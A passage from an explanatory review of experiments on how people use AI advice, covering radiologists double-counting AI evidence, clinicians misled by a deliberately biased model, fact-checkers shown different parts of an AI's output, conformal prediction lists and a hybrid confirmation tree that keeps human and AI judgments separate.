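For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a certain condition. A faint shadow appears on the X-rays of 60 of these 100, and also on the X-rays of 180 of the 900 healthy patients. Of the 240 patients with a shadow, 60 are ill, so a radiologist who sees it should put the chance of illness at 25%. If the AI reacts only to the same shadow, it also reports 25%. This gives the radiologist no new information, so the right answer is still 25%.

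By contrast, a radiologist who treats the AI's report as separate evidence counts the same shadow twice. Before anyone looks at the X-ray, the odds of illness are 1 to 9. The shadow appears in 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, so seeing it triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The radiologist then takes the AI's 25% estimate, which is based on the same shadow, as a second, equally strong sign and triples the odds again to 9 to 9, or 50%.

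If this radiologist recommends follow-up whenever the chance of illness is above 30%, the AI's report changes the decision for all 240 patients. The radiologist catches the 60 ill patients they would have missed without the AI, but also sends 180 healthy people for follow-up. This is worse even if a missed illness counts for twice as much as an unnecessary follow-up.

Automation neglect makes the overshoot smaller. If the radiologist gives the AI half its proper weight, the second tripling becomes a factor of about 1.7 and the estimate ends at 37%. That is still above the threshold, so the same 180 healthy people go for follow-up. Automation neglect and double counting can therefore occur together, and persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would make the double counting worse.

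The example also suggests why confident negative reports do no harm. Of the 760 patients whose X-rays show no shadow, 720 are healthy, so the chance of illness is about 5%. Counting this evidence twice lowers the estimate to just under 3%, which changes no decision.

In the experiment, even radiologists who had not seen the AI's output made errors that correlated with the AI's. Among patients whom the specialists judged not to have a condition, these radiologists gave higher probabilities of it where the AI did, because the same X-rays misled both.

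Double counting can happen without a confidence score or a rationale, because a radiologist who sees only "abnormal" can also mistake it for a second opinion. CheXpert's probability was both its verdict and its confidence score, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a hospital hid the score and kept the verdict. It supports withholding the AI's whole output in some cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should diagnose each patient, based on accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. Given how radiologists used the AI, the best choice for most patients was either the AI alone or a radiologist without it. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's output with their own judgment, it would be best to show them the output for many more patients.

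Moehring suggests two remedies in the interview with Krass. The first is to train people to reason better about such probabilities. The experiment gives only modest reason to expect this to work, because its participants had already seen 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and knew that the AI used only the image. The second is to train the AI to concentrate on information that the radiologist isn't already using. The two readings would then overlap less, which would reduce shared difficulty, but the AI might be less accurate on its own.

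People can also give an AI too little weight because they overestimate their own information. Moehring describes a separate experiment in which this was the main reason human fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that was 95% sure. They did worse than the AI alone when it was very confident. Radiologists, by contrast, judged the accuracy of their own readings about right but underestimated the AI's. Reviewers like the fact-checkers may need feedback on their own mistakes, while those like the radiologists may need a better sense of how accurate the AI is.

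### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately built mistakes into an AI, because its natural mistakes are often too few or too disputed for a clear test. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

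Each clinician judged two cases without AI, then three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. The biased model relied on irrelevant features. For example, one version diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The map could show that the biased model had relied on a feature outside the lungs, so an alert clinician could notice the fault.

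| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat-map explanations recovered only about 2 of them. This recovery was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from slight additional harm to a gain of about 7 points. The explanations therefore did not undo the harm, but they had no detectable harmful effect of their own. Hiding them would not have solved the problem, because the clinicians' errors came from seeing the biased verdict.

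The heat maps may have failed because they were hard to use. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but a clinician must still work out whether those parts were relevant. Most hospital doctors are also less skilled than radiologists at reading X-rays. A written sentence such as "the patient is over 80, so pneumonia is likely" would have made the bias much clearer, provided it accurately described how the model reached its answer.

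Later trials replaced the image model with a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through written cases, either with their usual reference sources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, not a significant difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. As in the radiology experiment, professionals had access to a system that outperformed them and gained little. The physicians asked GPT-4 their own questions and could read its reasons, so a lack of explanations is unlikely to have caused the small gain.

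A second trial tested how physicians perform when a language model gives them wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians six cases with a model's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the group given sound advice, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The comparison overstates over-reliance because the second group had good advice rather than none.

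Neither trial compared a language model's verdict with and without its rationale. Of the experiments with professionals described here, only the MIT Solve study made this comparison, and most of its evaluators were students.

### Real mistakes, planted mistakes and disputed answers

The MIT Solve and radiology experiments used mistakes the AI had made on real applications and real patients, so their results should carry over better to working systems than results from planted errors. But both had to use expert opinion to decide what counted as a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues tried several other standards, including a lower threshold and the judgments of the other participants, and found the same pattern. All of these standards depend on people reading the same X-rays, so they leave out errors that everyone shares. If a tumour is invisible on the image, the AI, the radiologist and the specialists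 may all miss it, and their answers would be recorded as correct.

Planting errors avoids some of this uncertainty, since the researchers know what they changed, and it produces enough wrong verdicts to measure catch rates. However, the mix of errors is artificial. In Jabbour's experiment, half of the AI's advice came from a biased model, which would soon make hospital staff suspicious. A clinician who works with a model for months could also notice that it diagnoses pneumonia in nearly every elderly patient, but three cases are too few to see the pattern, so the test may have been too hard in this respect. Written cases also prevent clinicians from examining the patient or ordering another test, the main ways to get evidence that doesn't depend on the AI.

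Written rationales appeared to halve the rate of overrides at MIT Solve, while heat maps made no detectable difference to clinicians. It is risky to conclude from this that text is more harmful than heat maps, because the studies differed in participants, tasks and kinds of AI error, and the override figure probably depends on a handful of proposals.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, define an AI's influence as its capacity to change a person's mind, or at least their confidence. They applied a set of influence measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed on up to 81% of decisions, but agreement is weak evidence of influence because both may have recognised the same easy cases.

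The measures use the clinician's first answer as well as the final one. The measure of self-anchoring compares the odds that clinicians wrongly keep their own answer with the odds that they rightly switch to the AI's. If clinicians wrongly keep their answer in 12 of 100 decisions and rightly switch in 2, the ratio is about 6.7. In the study of MRI scans it was 6.94, so refusing good advice was a much larger problem there than the rate of agreement would suggest. The AI's influence was strongest in the X-ray study. A hospital that hid the AI's reasons from both groups would be treating them as if they had the same weakness, but the MRI readers may have needed a better reason to change their minds.

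## Experiments comparing partial displays

To find out which part of an AI's output misleads reviewers, researchers have to show different parts to different people while keeping the AI and the cases the same. Jain and colleagues did this with their fact-checking assistant. They started from 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence, and the majority's answer counted as correct.

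The assistant is also a version of Gemini, trained on fact-checks that people wrote in the same format. Its verdict and confidence score summarise 50 attempts at fact-checking each sentence. A second model, trained on people's preferences between fact-checks, picks one attempt to show raters. It normally picks only from attempts that reached the majority rating, so the quotations raters see normally come from an attempt that supported the AI's verdict.

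### One fact-check shown in nine ways

The researchers hired ten separate groups of raters through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. A group had 72 people on average, and each person rated about 36 sentences. Everyone could research the sentences online. The groups differed in what else they saw:

- nothing from the AI
- the AI's search results
- the evidence, meaning the search results and the quotations the AI had picked from them
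- one of six combinations of the verdict, the confidence score and the rationale, which always came with its evidence
- two complete fact-checks, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdict was right on about 169 of them and wrong on 111. The researchers reduced all ratings to "accurate" or "inaccurate", so a rater who was right about one of the 111 had disagreed with the AI, and accuracy on those 111 is the catch rate. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the paper's regression results or its other percentages.

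| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Verdict and confidence score | about 78% | about 53% | about 68% |
| Evidence, rationale and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Evidence, rationale, verdict and confidence score | 84% | about 46% | about 69% |
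| Two opposing fact-checks | about 69% | about 59% | 64.9% |

Only the evidence display significantly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences (p = 0.023). Of the AI's 111 mistakes, an average rater would repeat about 43 working alone, 40 with the evidence, and 61 with the rationale and verdict as well. But on the 169 sentences the AI judged correctly, the average rater would make about 49 mistakes working alone, 35 with the evidence, and 24 with the rationale and verdict as well. The fuller display's gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy with it did not differ significantly from accuracy without help.

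The evidence may still have done harm where the AI was wrong. With this amount of data, its true effect on the catch rate could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 10. The overall gain from the evidence is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers compared nine displays with one unaided group. A strict correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006. The harm from showing a rationale together with a verdict would meet that threshold (p < 0.001), but the gain from the evidence would not.

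Raters were slower with each of the nine displays than without aid. Those who saw only the search results took longest. Those who saw the evidence were also much slower, perhaps because they opened the linked pages.

### Is a verdict safe without its score?

Jain and colleagues found significant over-reliance when raters saw a verdict with a confidence score (p = 0.042), but not when they saw the verdict alone. These figures don't show that the score causes the over-reliance, or that a designer can safely hide the score and keep the verdict.

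The regression measures how much each display changes the log odds that a rater is right about a sentence the AI got wrong. Showing the verdict with a score changed the log odds by −0.356, which lowers the catch rate from 61.5% to about 53%. The paper gives a single range, from −0.343 to −0.172, for both the verdict alone and the rationales without a verdict. The verdict alone therefore lowered the catch rate to between 53% and 57%, with a p-value between 0.054 and roughly 0.34.

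At the near end of that range, the two results are almost the same. With a standard error just under 0.18, an effect of −0.356 gives a 95% interval for the catch rate of 44.2 to 61.2%, which just excludes the unaided rate of 61.5%, while an effect of −0.343 gives 44.4 to 61.6%, which just includes it.

To learn whether the score adds harm, we have to compare the two displays with each other, not each with unaided work. Their effects differ by at most 0.184, about one standard error, and chance could easily produce that gap even if the score had no effect. In the displays with a rationale and a verdict, adding the score moved the estimate slightly in the other direction, from −0.768 to −0.636.

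The rationale seems to matter more. The display that combined a verdict with a rationale was the most harmful in this experiment. It did worse than both the verdict alone and the rationale without a verdict by at least 0.425, more than twice the standard error.

### Sending only the doubtful sentences to people

People do better than the AI on the 280 sentences, so Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and let a majority vote of human raters decide the rest. This method, which they call confidence-based hybridization, does not require showing raters the score.

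| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 236 |
| AI, with unaided people on the 280 | 89.3% | 205 |
| AI, with evidence-assisted people on the 280 | 91.3% | 167 |

Both improvements were statistically significant. The majority vote of people shown evidence was correct on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of people without help. When people rated every sentence, without routing, even people with AI help were no more accurate than the AI, because the AI was so accurate where it was confident.

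The last row probably overstates what the evidence contributed. The unaided votes came from the first round. To get enough votes with evidence, the researchers later ran a new round open to everyone who had taken part before, so some of these raters were more practised. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate the result, although the best thresholds in later data fell in a similar range. Routing also has a built-in limit, because more than 120 of the AI's mistakes were on sentences above the threshold and never reached a person.

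Routing also changes which display is best. Compared with raters who saw the evidence, raters who saw the rationale and verdict were about 7 points more accurate where the AI was right and 19 points less accurate where it was wrong. If those differences held everywhere, showing the evidence would give higher accuracy whenever the AI was right less than about 74% of the time, as was the case on the 280 sentences. On sentences where the AI is right 92% of the time, raters with the rationale and verdict would be right about 83% of the time and raters with the evidence 78%. But raters with the rationale and verdict would catch 45% of the AI's errors, compared with 64% for raters with the evidence.

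### What practice and bonuses changed

In a later wave, many of the same raters had become better at fact-checking, and unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Showing the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full display, with rationale, verdict and score, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). With majority votes and routing, the system was right 90.3% of the time with unaided people, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full display. Practice alone had brought the unaided version a point closer to the earlier 91.3%.

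A likely explanation is that practised raters can find good web pages themselves, so the AI's quotations help them little, while a well-argued wrong conclusion can still mislead them. People could take part in several versions in this wave, so the comparison is less clean than the original. Still, the finding suggests that a company can't assume a display tested on new raters will work the same way for those raters some months later.

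A bonus for accuracy did not stop raters from over-relying on the AI, contrary to what the maze experiments would predict. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. This raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the evidence, rationale and verdict still had a catch rate of only about 40%. Checking a fact takes much longer than following a line through a maze, and the bonus may not have been worth that effort once an answer was on the screen.

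### Evidence next to a verdict

Hiding the verdict may be unnecessary if people read the evidence anyway. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied a display that always showed the verdict and a certainty score, with the evidence one click away. Their 208 participants checked eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. Each claim came with two documents that an open language model had used to reach its verdict. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group saw no explanation, a second saw a rationale for the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

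| What participants saw | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and score | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Verdict, score and rationale | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Verdict, score and explanation of certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdict, and discrimination (d′) was about 1.0 in all three groups. But both kinds of explanation led people to open less of the evidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that an explanation often seemed sufficient by itself or with a single document. This matters for independence because a person who reads the AI's summary and skips the source can't notice what the summary left out. Some participants did compare the explanations with the evidence, and one reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its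 explanations.

Participants used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty score was high and 47% of the time when it was low, even though the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels.

Every participant in this experiment saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment can't show what hiding it would do. In a small pilot study with no time limit, participants who only had to say whether a claim was true often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to make people consider the AI. The pilot suggests that reviewers with enough time and readable evidence may need the verdict less than designers assume.

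Retrieved text has drawbacks too. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI's answers with only a PDF of the source, with passages retrieved from it, or with an explanation from a language model. Passages and explanations both made checking more efficient without reducing accuracy. But explanations led people to rely on the AI more and miss errors, while passages led them to rely on it less, and they tended to reject correct answers. The paper speculates that people preferred to reject an answer when the passages did not fully confirm it.

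### Arguments for both answers

Another way to avoid a one-sided rationale is to show the best case for each answer and hide only which side the AI favours. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw two opposing fact-checks did not over-rely on the AI when it was wrong, but they did no better than unaided raters when it was right. They may have ignored the display, which contained twice as much text as any other. The AI also had no training in arguing for both sides, and the program used the best attempt that reached each conclusion.

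*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) found a clearer trade-off among people reporting illegal content on online platforms. The AI gave some of them evidence for and against, and others a conventional explanation. The AI's errors reduced accuracy less in the group that saw evidence on both sides. But when the AI made no error, this group was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the group given a conventional explanation, and took a median of 236 seconds instead of 204. Two-sided evidence also did not reduce over-removal when the AI mistakenly applied the rules too broadly.

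Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested two-sided arguments on questions most people can't answer, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people could chat with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 before choosing between two answers. Half also saw its arguments for each answer.

The AI alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the AI. Those who also saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the AI. This doesn't show that the arguments helped, because the two groups may not differ from each other, just as the verdict with a score and the verdict alone may not in the fact-checking study. The researchers found no overall advantage for the arguments, and neither group did better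 than a person who accepted every answer. The two-sided display in Palod's experiment also reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but by an amount that could be due to chance.

Recchia and colleagues use this comparison with simple acceptance to question an influential result. Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. In the reanalysis, people who answered factual exam questions correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered wrongly (an average of 4.5, compared with 5.6), and people were most accurate when they sent none. This suggests that many people answered the questions they knew and took the model's answer for the rest. People who do this become more accurate, but they catch the model's errors only on questions they can already answer.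 The pattern could also arise because harder questions led to longer conversations.

### Research that starts from the AI's answer

Open access to the web might protect people from an AI's mistakes, since it gives them information that the AI didn't choose. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions from the same four fields over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, revised their estimates after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised them again after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was wrong on 12 of the questions.

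Participants' final answers were right 74% of the time, no better than GPT-4's 75%. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after their own research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose more when the answer was right, so the research had some value. But many participants said they became more confident in the AI because they had found nothing to contradict it.

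Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. Bias probably played a part, but an unbiased person would have shown some of the same pattern. Suppose someone thinks the AI is 75% likely to be right, and 20 minutes of research would turn up a contradiction for one in five wrong answers and for no right ones. If they find no contradiction, they should raise their estimate to 79%, so even correct reasoning would make them more confident in four out of five wrong answers. The mistake would be to raise it to 95%, as if a contradiction would have been easy to find had the answer been wrong.

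The experiment also had no group that researched the questions before seeing the AI's answer, so it can't show how much that answer distorted the research. Showing the answer only after people have done their own research would allow this comparison.

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions did not improve their accuracy, which was 73%. Their confidence rose as much as the other group's when GPT-4 was wrong, and less when it was right. Experts later judged that only 39% of the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those that GPT-4 had labelled high priority, the share was 55%.

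### Showing more than one answer

A designer can also hide the AI's top answer inside a short list. Conformal prediction builds such lists so that they contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, for example 90%. The designer takes 1,000 images with known labels and checks what probability the AI gave to each image's right label. If this probability is at least 8% for 90% of the images, the system lists every label with a probability of 8% or more for each new image. The exact method adds a small correction. For a picture that the AI rates as 60% dog, 25% wolf, 10% fox and 5% cat, the list is dog, wolf and fox.

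The list hides which label the AI prefers and by how much. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that this makes it harder to say how even a rational person should use the list. The list's length does reveal something about the AI's confidence, since the AI lists more labels when it is unsure.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) measured accuracy and speed on three labelling tasks, including recognising objects and identifying the emotion in a text. On all three, people were more accurate with conformal prediction sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. They mostly did better with fixed-length lists than with no help. The experiment did not include a display with the AI's single best answer, so it does not show whether hiding that answer helps.

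*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal lists, which are designed to contain the correct answer 90% of the time, with displays of the AI's top answer or a fixed number of answers. On easy images, people who saw conformal lists were no more accurate than those who saw the other displays, and were sometimes less accurate. On images unlike those the AI had learned from, the lists had some advantage, especially when they were short. People most need a second opinion on such images, but the 90% rate may not hold there, because the method assumes that new images resemble the ones the designer used to set the rule.

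A list can also force reviewers to share the AI's errors. Suppose the AI's top label is right on 750 of 1,000 images and the list contains the right label on 900. On the other 100, the AI is wrong, and so is any reviewer who picks from the list. Even a perfect reviewer who stays within the list can correct only 150 of the AI's 250 mistakes. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* describes participants who avoided this problem by deciding on a label themselves and then checking whether the list contained it, so they could still notice when the right label was missing.

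A display can also split the AI's advice by the kind of input it comes from. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a single overall recommendation with versions that added separate recommendations for each kind of input, explanations, or both. The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who always followed it would have made the right choice in 75% of cases. People followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of cases with the overall recommendation alone and 66.9% with both additions. The improvement came from following the AI more often, not from getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

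### An explanation without a recommendation

If people skim explanations because the answer is already in front of them, removing the answer might make them read more carefully. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, using questions about which of two meals contained more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. A simulated AI gave some participants a recommendation with an explanation. Participants in a separate experiment saw only an explanation, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and had to work out the answer from it.

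The researchers measured immediate benefit as the improvement on the question where help was available, and learning as the improvement on a later question, answered without help, that depended on the same nutritional fact. They expressed both as a share of the possible improvement, so a person who went from 60% to 76% correct would score 0.4.

| | Immediate benefit | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 |
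| No AI help, same experiment | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| No AI help, same experiment | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Both kinds of help improved people's immediate decisions, but only those who saw the explanation without a recommendation learned significantly more than people who worked without help. A repeat of the experiment with new participants gave the same results. In another experiment, people who answered before they saw the recommendation and explanation also made better decisions but did not learn. People who don't enjoy mental effort learned less from the explanation-only display (0.26) than people who do (0.39).

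People's learning is indirect evidence that they thought about the explanation, which is a reasonable first step towards catching errors. But the simulated AI was always right, so the experiment could not measure whether people would catch its errors. Gajos and Mamykina acknowledge this limitation and call for tests of how well the design works when the AI makes mistakes.

Such an explanation may give the recommendation away. If one meal contains avocado and the explanation mentions that avocados are high in fat, only one answer makes sense. A false statement about avocados would lead a careful reader to the wrong meal, and people who knew little about nutrition would have no way to notice. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues partly tests this with a real AI that made mistakes. Rationales without a verdict raised accuracy where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the rationales'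 effects were in the −0.343 to −0.172 range described above. This implies that reviewers caught 53 to 57% of the AI's errors instead of 61.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant but suggests harm.

### Influence through the choice of evidence

Evidence can also reveal the AI's verdict, even when every quotation is genuine. Suppose ten independent web pages discuss a sentence, and each has a 70% chance of supporting it if it is accurate and a 30% chance if it is not. A rater who starts undecided and reads three random pages, all supportive, should conclude that the sentence is 93% likely to be accurate. Now suppose the AI reads all ten pages and shows the rater three that support its verdict. It could find three supportive pages for 99.8% of accurate sentences and 62% of inaccurate ones, so the same three quotations now justify only a 62% probability that the sentence is accurate.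 A rater who doesn't know how the AI chose the quotations will be far too confident.

The fact-checking assistant selects in roughly this way, though it isn't meant to hide anything and its training encourages it to search for information on both sides. The program rejects any attempt whose rationale doesn't cite every selected quotation, and raters see an attempt that reached the AI's verdict. The quotations can therefore omit a page that the AI found but treated as unimportant. Raters could open the full search results, but the group that had only those results did no better than unaided raters (68.7% against 67.3%), so giving people everything is not an obvious remedy.

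People also have trouble judging the sources they are given. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the publications so that familiar names wouldn't sway participants. Participants complained, and some guessed at reliability from the style of the text. Some trusted documents more because they contained statistics, although they couldn't know where the numbers came from. In a small test in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), four language-processing researchers judged 20 claims with conflicting evidence. Reliable background on the media outlets made them more accurate, but partly AI-generated background tended to mislead them.

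Showing evidence may have done no measurable harm on average because it helped raters with some of the AI's wrong verdicts and misled them on others. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, but they point out that the evidence may be sound even when the verdict is wrong. Seeing the quotation would help raters correct the mistake if the AI had found the right quotation and misread it, but the quotations could mislead them if the AI had never found the right page.

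A further experiment could distinguish between these cases using existing technology. On each of the 280 doubtful sentences, some of the AI's attempts concluded "accurate" and others "inaccurate". Researchers could randomly assign raters to see the quotations either from an attempt that concluded "accurate" or from one that concluded "inaccurate". If the two groups' ratings differed by more than chance, the AI's selection of evidence would be the cause.

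## Keeping the judgments apart and combining them afterwards

Even genuine quotations can influence a reviewer, because the AI chose them. The surest way to prevent influence is to show the reviewer nothing from the AI and let a fixed rule combine the two answers. Berger and colleagues tested one such procedure, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree, for questions with two possible answers. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who also sees nothing from the AI, decides. The AI's answer can prevail only if at least one person gave the same answer without seeing it.

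The researchers simulated this procedure rather than having people work under it. From ten existing datasets, they took judgments that people had made without AI, formed every possible pair of people for each case, and calculated what the tree would have decided. They then compared the results with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice. The datasets contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists, colonoscopy specialists and lay volunteers.

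The tree was more accurate than showing advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Its drawback is that it required a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, according to the paper's main text, though the paper's table gives 20% for the lowest dataset.

The gain also depends on how well the second person performs. When the second person was in the top third of performers, the tree beat advice by 17 points for the weakest first reviewers and 5.6 points for the strongest. When the second person was in the bottom third, the tree did 1 to 3 points worse than advice. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest reserving senior staff for disagreements.

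They also compared the tree with 16 displays that they described as including explanations. The tree did better than 11, about as well as two and worse than three. The researchers counted a win if the tree's advantage was more likely than not to exceed one percentage point, and in four of the 11 wins that probability was only 51 to 55%. Another three wins were against displays that highlighted words or gave examples without the AI's verdict, so people had no recommendation to follow. The remaining four wins were fairly clear, and were against displays that gave both a verdict and reasons. All three losses were in the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where a second person was only slightly more accurate than chance.

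### Where the gain comes from

If everyone's errors are independent and both people are equally accurate, the tree's accuracy follows from three ways of reaching the right answer. Write *h* for a person's accuracy and *a* for the AI's:

tree = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers cases where the first reviewer and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the first reviewer is right and the second reviewer agrees with them. The third covers cases where only the AI is right and the second reviewer agrees with the AI.

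For a person who sees the AI's advice, the formula uses the hit rate and false alarm rate introduced earlier, which are how often the person switches to the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong:

advice = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − *h*)*a* × hit rate

Across the ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI followed right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. If a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 80%, the tree's accuracy is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6%. If the person instead receives the AI's advice, accuracy is 0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082 = 75.4%. The table shows the number of wrong answers in 1,000 such cases.

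| First judgments | Cases | Wrong after advice | Wrong with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 240 | 158 | 72 |
| Only the person right | 140 | 28 | 42 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 246 | 174 |

The tree's whole advantage is in the second row, where people who saw right advice mostly kept their own wrong answer.

The two rates also give the measures of advice-taking, which are discrimination, d′ = z(0.34) − z(0.20) = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43, and response bias, c = −½(−0.41 − 0.84) = 0.63. People were slightly better than chance at telling right advice from wrong and strongly inclined to reject both.

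Persuading the reviewer in the example to accept more advice would raise accuracy, but not to the tree's level. With d′ fixed at 0.43, the reviewer would be most accurate accepting about 93% of right advice and 85% of wrong advice. Accuracy would then reach 80.4%, and the catch rate would fall to about 10%. A reviewer with no bias toward accepting or rejecting advice would need a d′ of about 1.05 to match the tree. Whether accepting more advice is enough depends on the task. For the hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people, Berger and colleagues calculate that people could have matched the tree just by taking more advice. For the book reviews, where people were slightly more accurate than the AI, they would have needed much better discrimination.

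In the example, the tree also beats the AI working alone, but this may not happen in practice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure to six datasets, and only the deepfake dataset also appears in the later comparison with advice. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgments. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. The tree can beat both the AI and the majority vote only if the AI is about as accurate as the people and its errors don't overlap too much with theirs. Where the AI is clearly better, the main reason to use the tree is that an organisation wants a person to approve every decision.

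### Separate judgments caught fewer of the AI's errors

The simplest argument for independence is that reviewers who never see the AI's answer will catch more of its mistakes. Single reviewers did, on average, across the ten datasets. But where the AI was wrong, the tree was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who saw the AI's advice, and 17 points less often than one person working alone. Where the AI was right, the tree was right 10 points more often than people who saw the advice.

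Part of the loss comes from the rule itself, which overturns a wrong AI answer only if two people in a row reject it. With independent errors, the tree in the example catches 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the AI's errors. An advised person starts with the right answer in 70% of these cases and keeps it 80% of the time, so they catch 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%.

The gap widens when people and the AI tend to find the same cases difficult. Suppose people are still right 70% of the time overall, but 73% of the time when the AI is right and 58% when it is wrong. The tree then catches 0.58 × 0.58 = 34% of the AI's errors and advised people catch 0.58 × 0.8 = 46%, a gap of 13 points instead of 7. The tree is still more accurate overall, at 80.9% against 75.0%.

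The datasets show the same mechanism. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The second person had not already answered the case, and whatever had misled the AI often misled them too. People who had reached the right answer themselves before seeing wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time.

These figures also suggest that the tree is more accurate mainly because the second person sided with the AI more often than an advised person did. In disagreements, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of cases where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. Treated as responses to advice, these rates give a d′ of 0.48 and a c of −0.31. An advised person's d′ was 0.43, so the second person was hardly better at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The difference in c was much larger, and siding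 with the AI more often raises accuracy when the AI is right 77% of the time. This is a rough calculation from averages over very different tasks, but it makes the tree's higher accuracy weak evidence that separate judgments are good at exposing the AI's mistakes.

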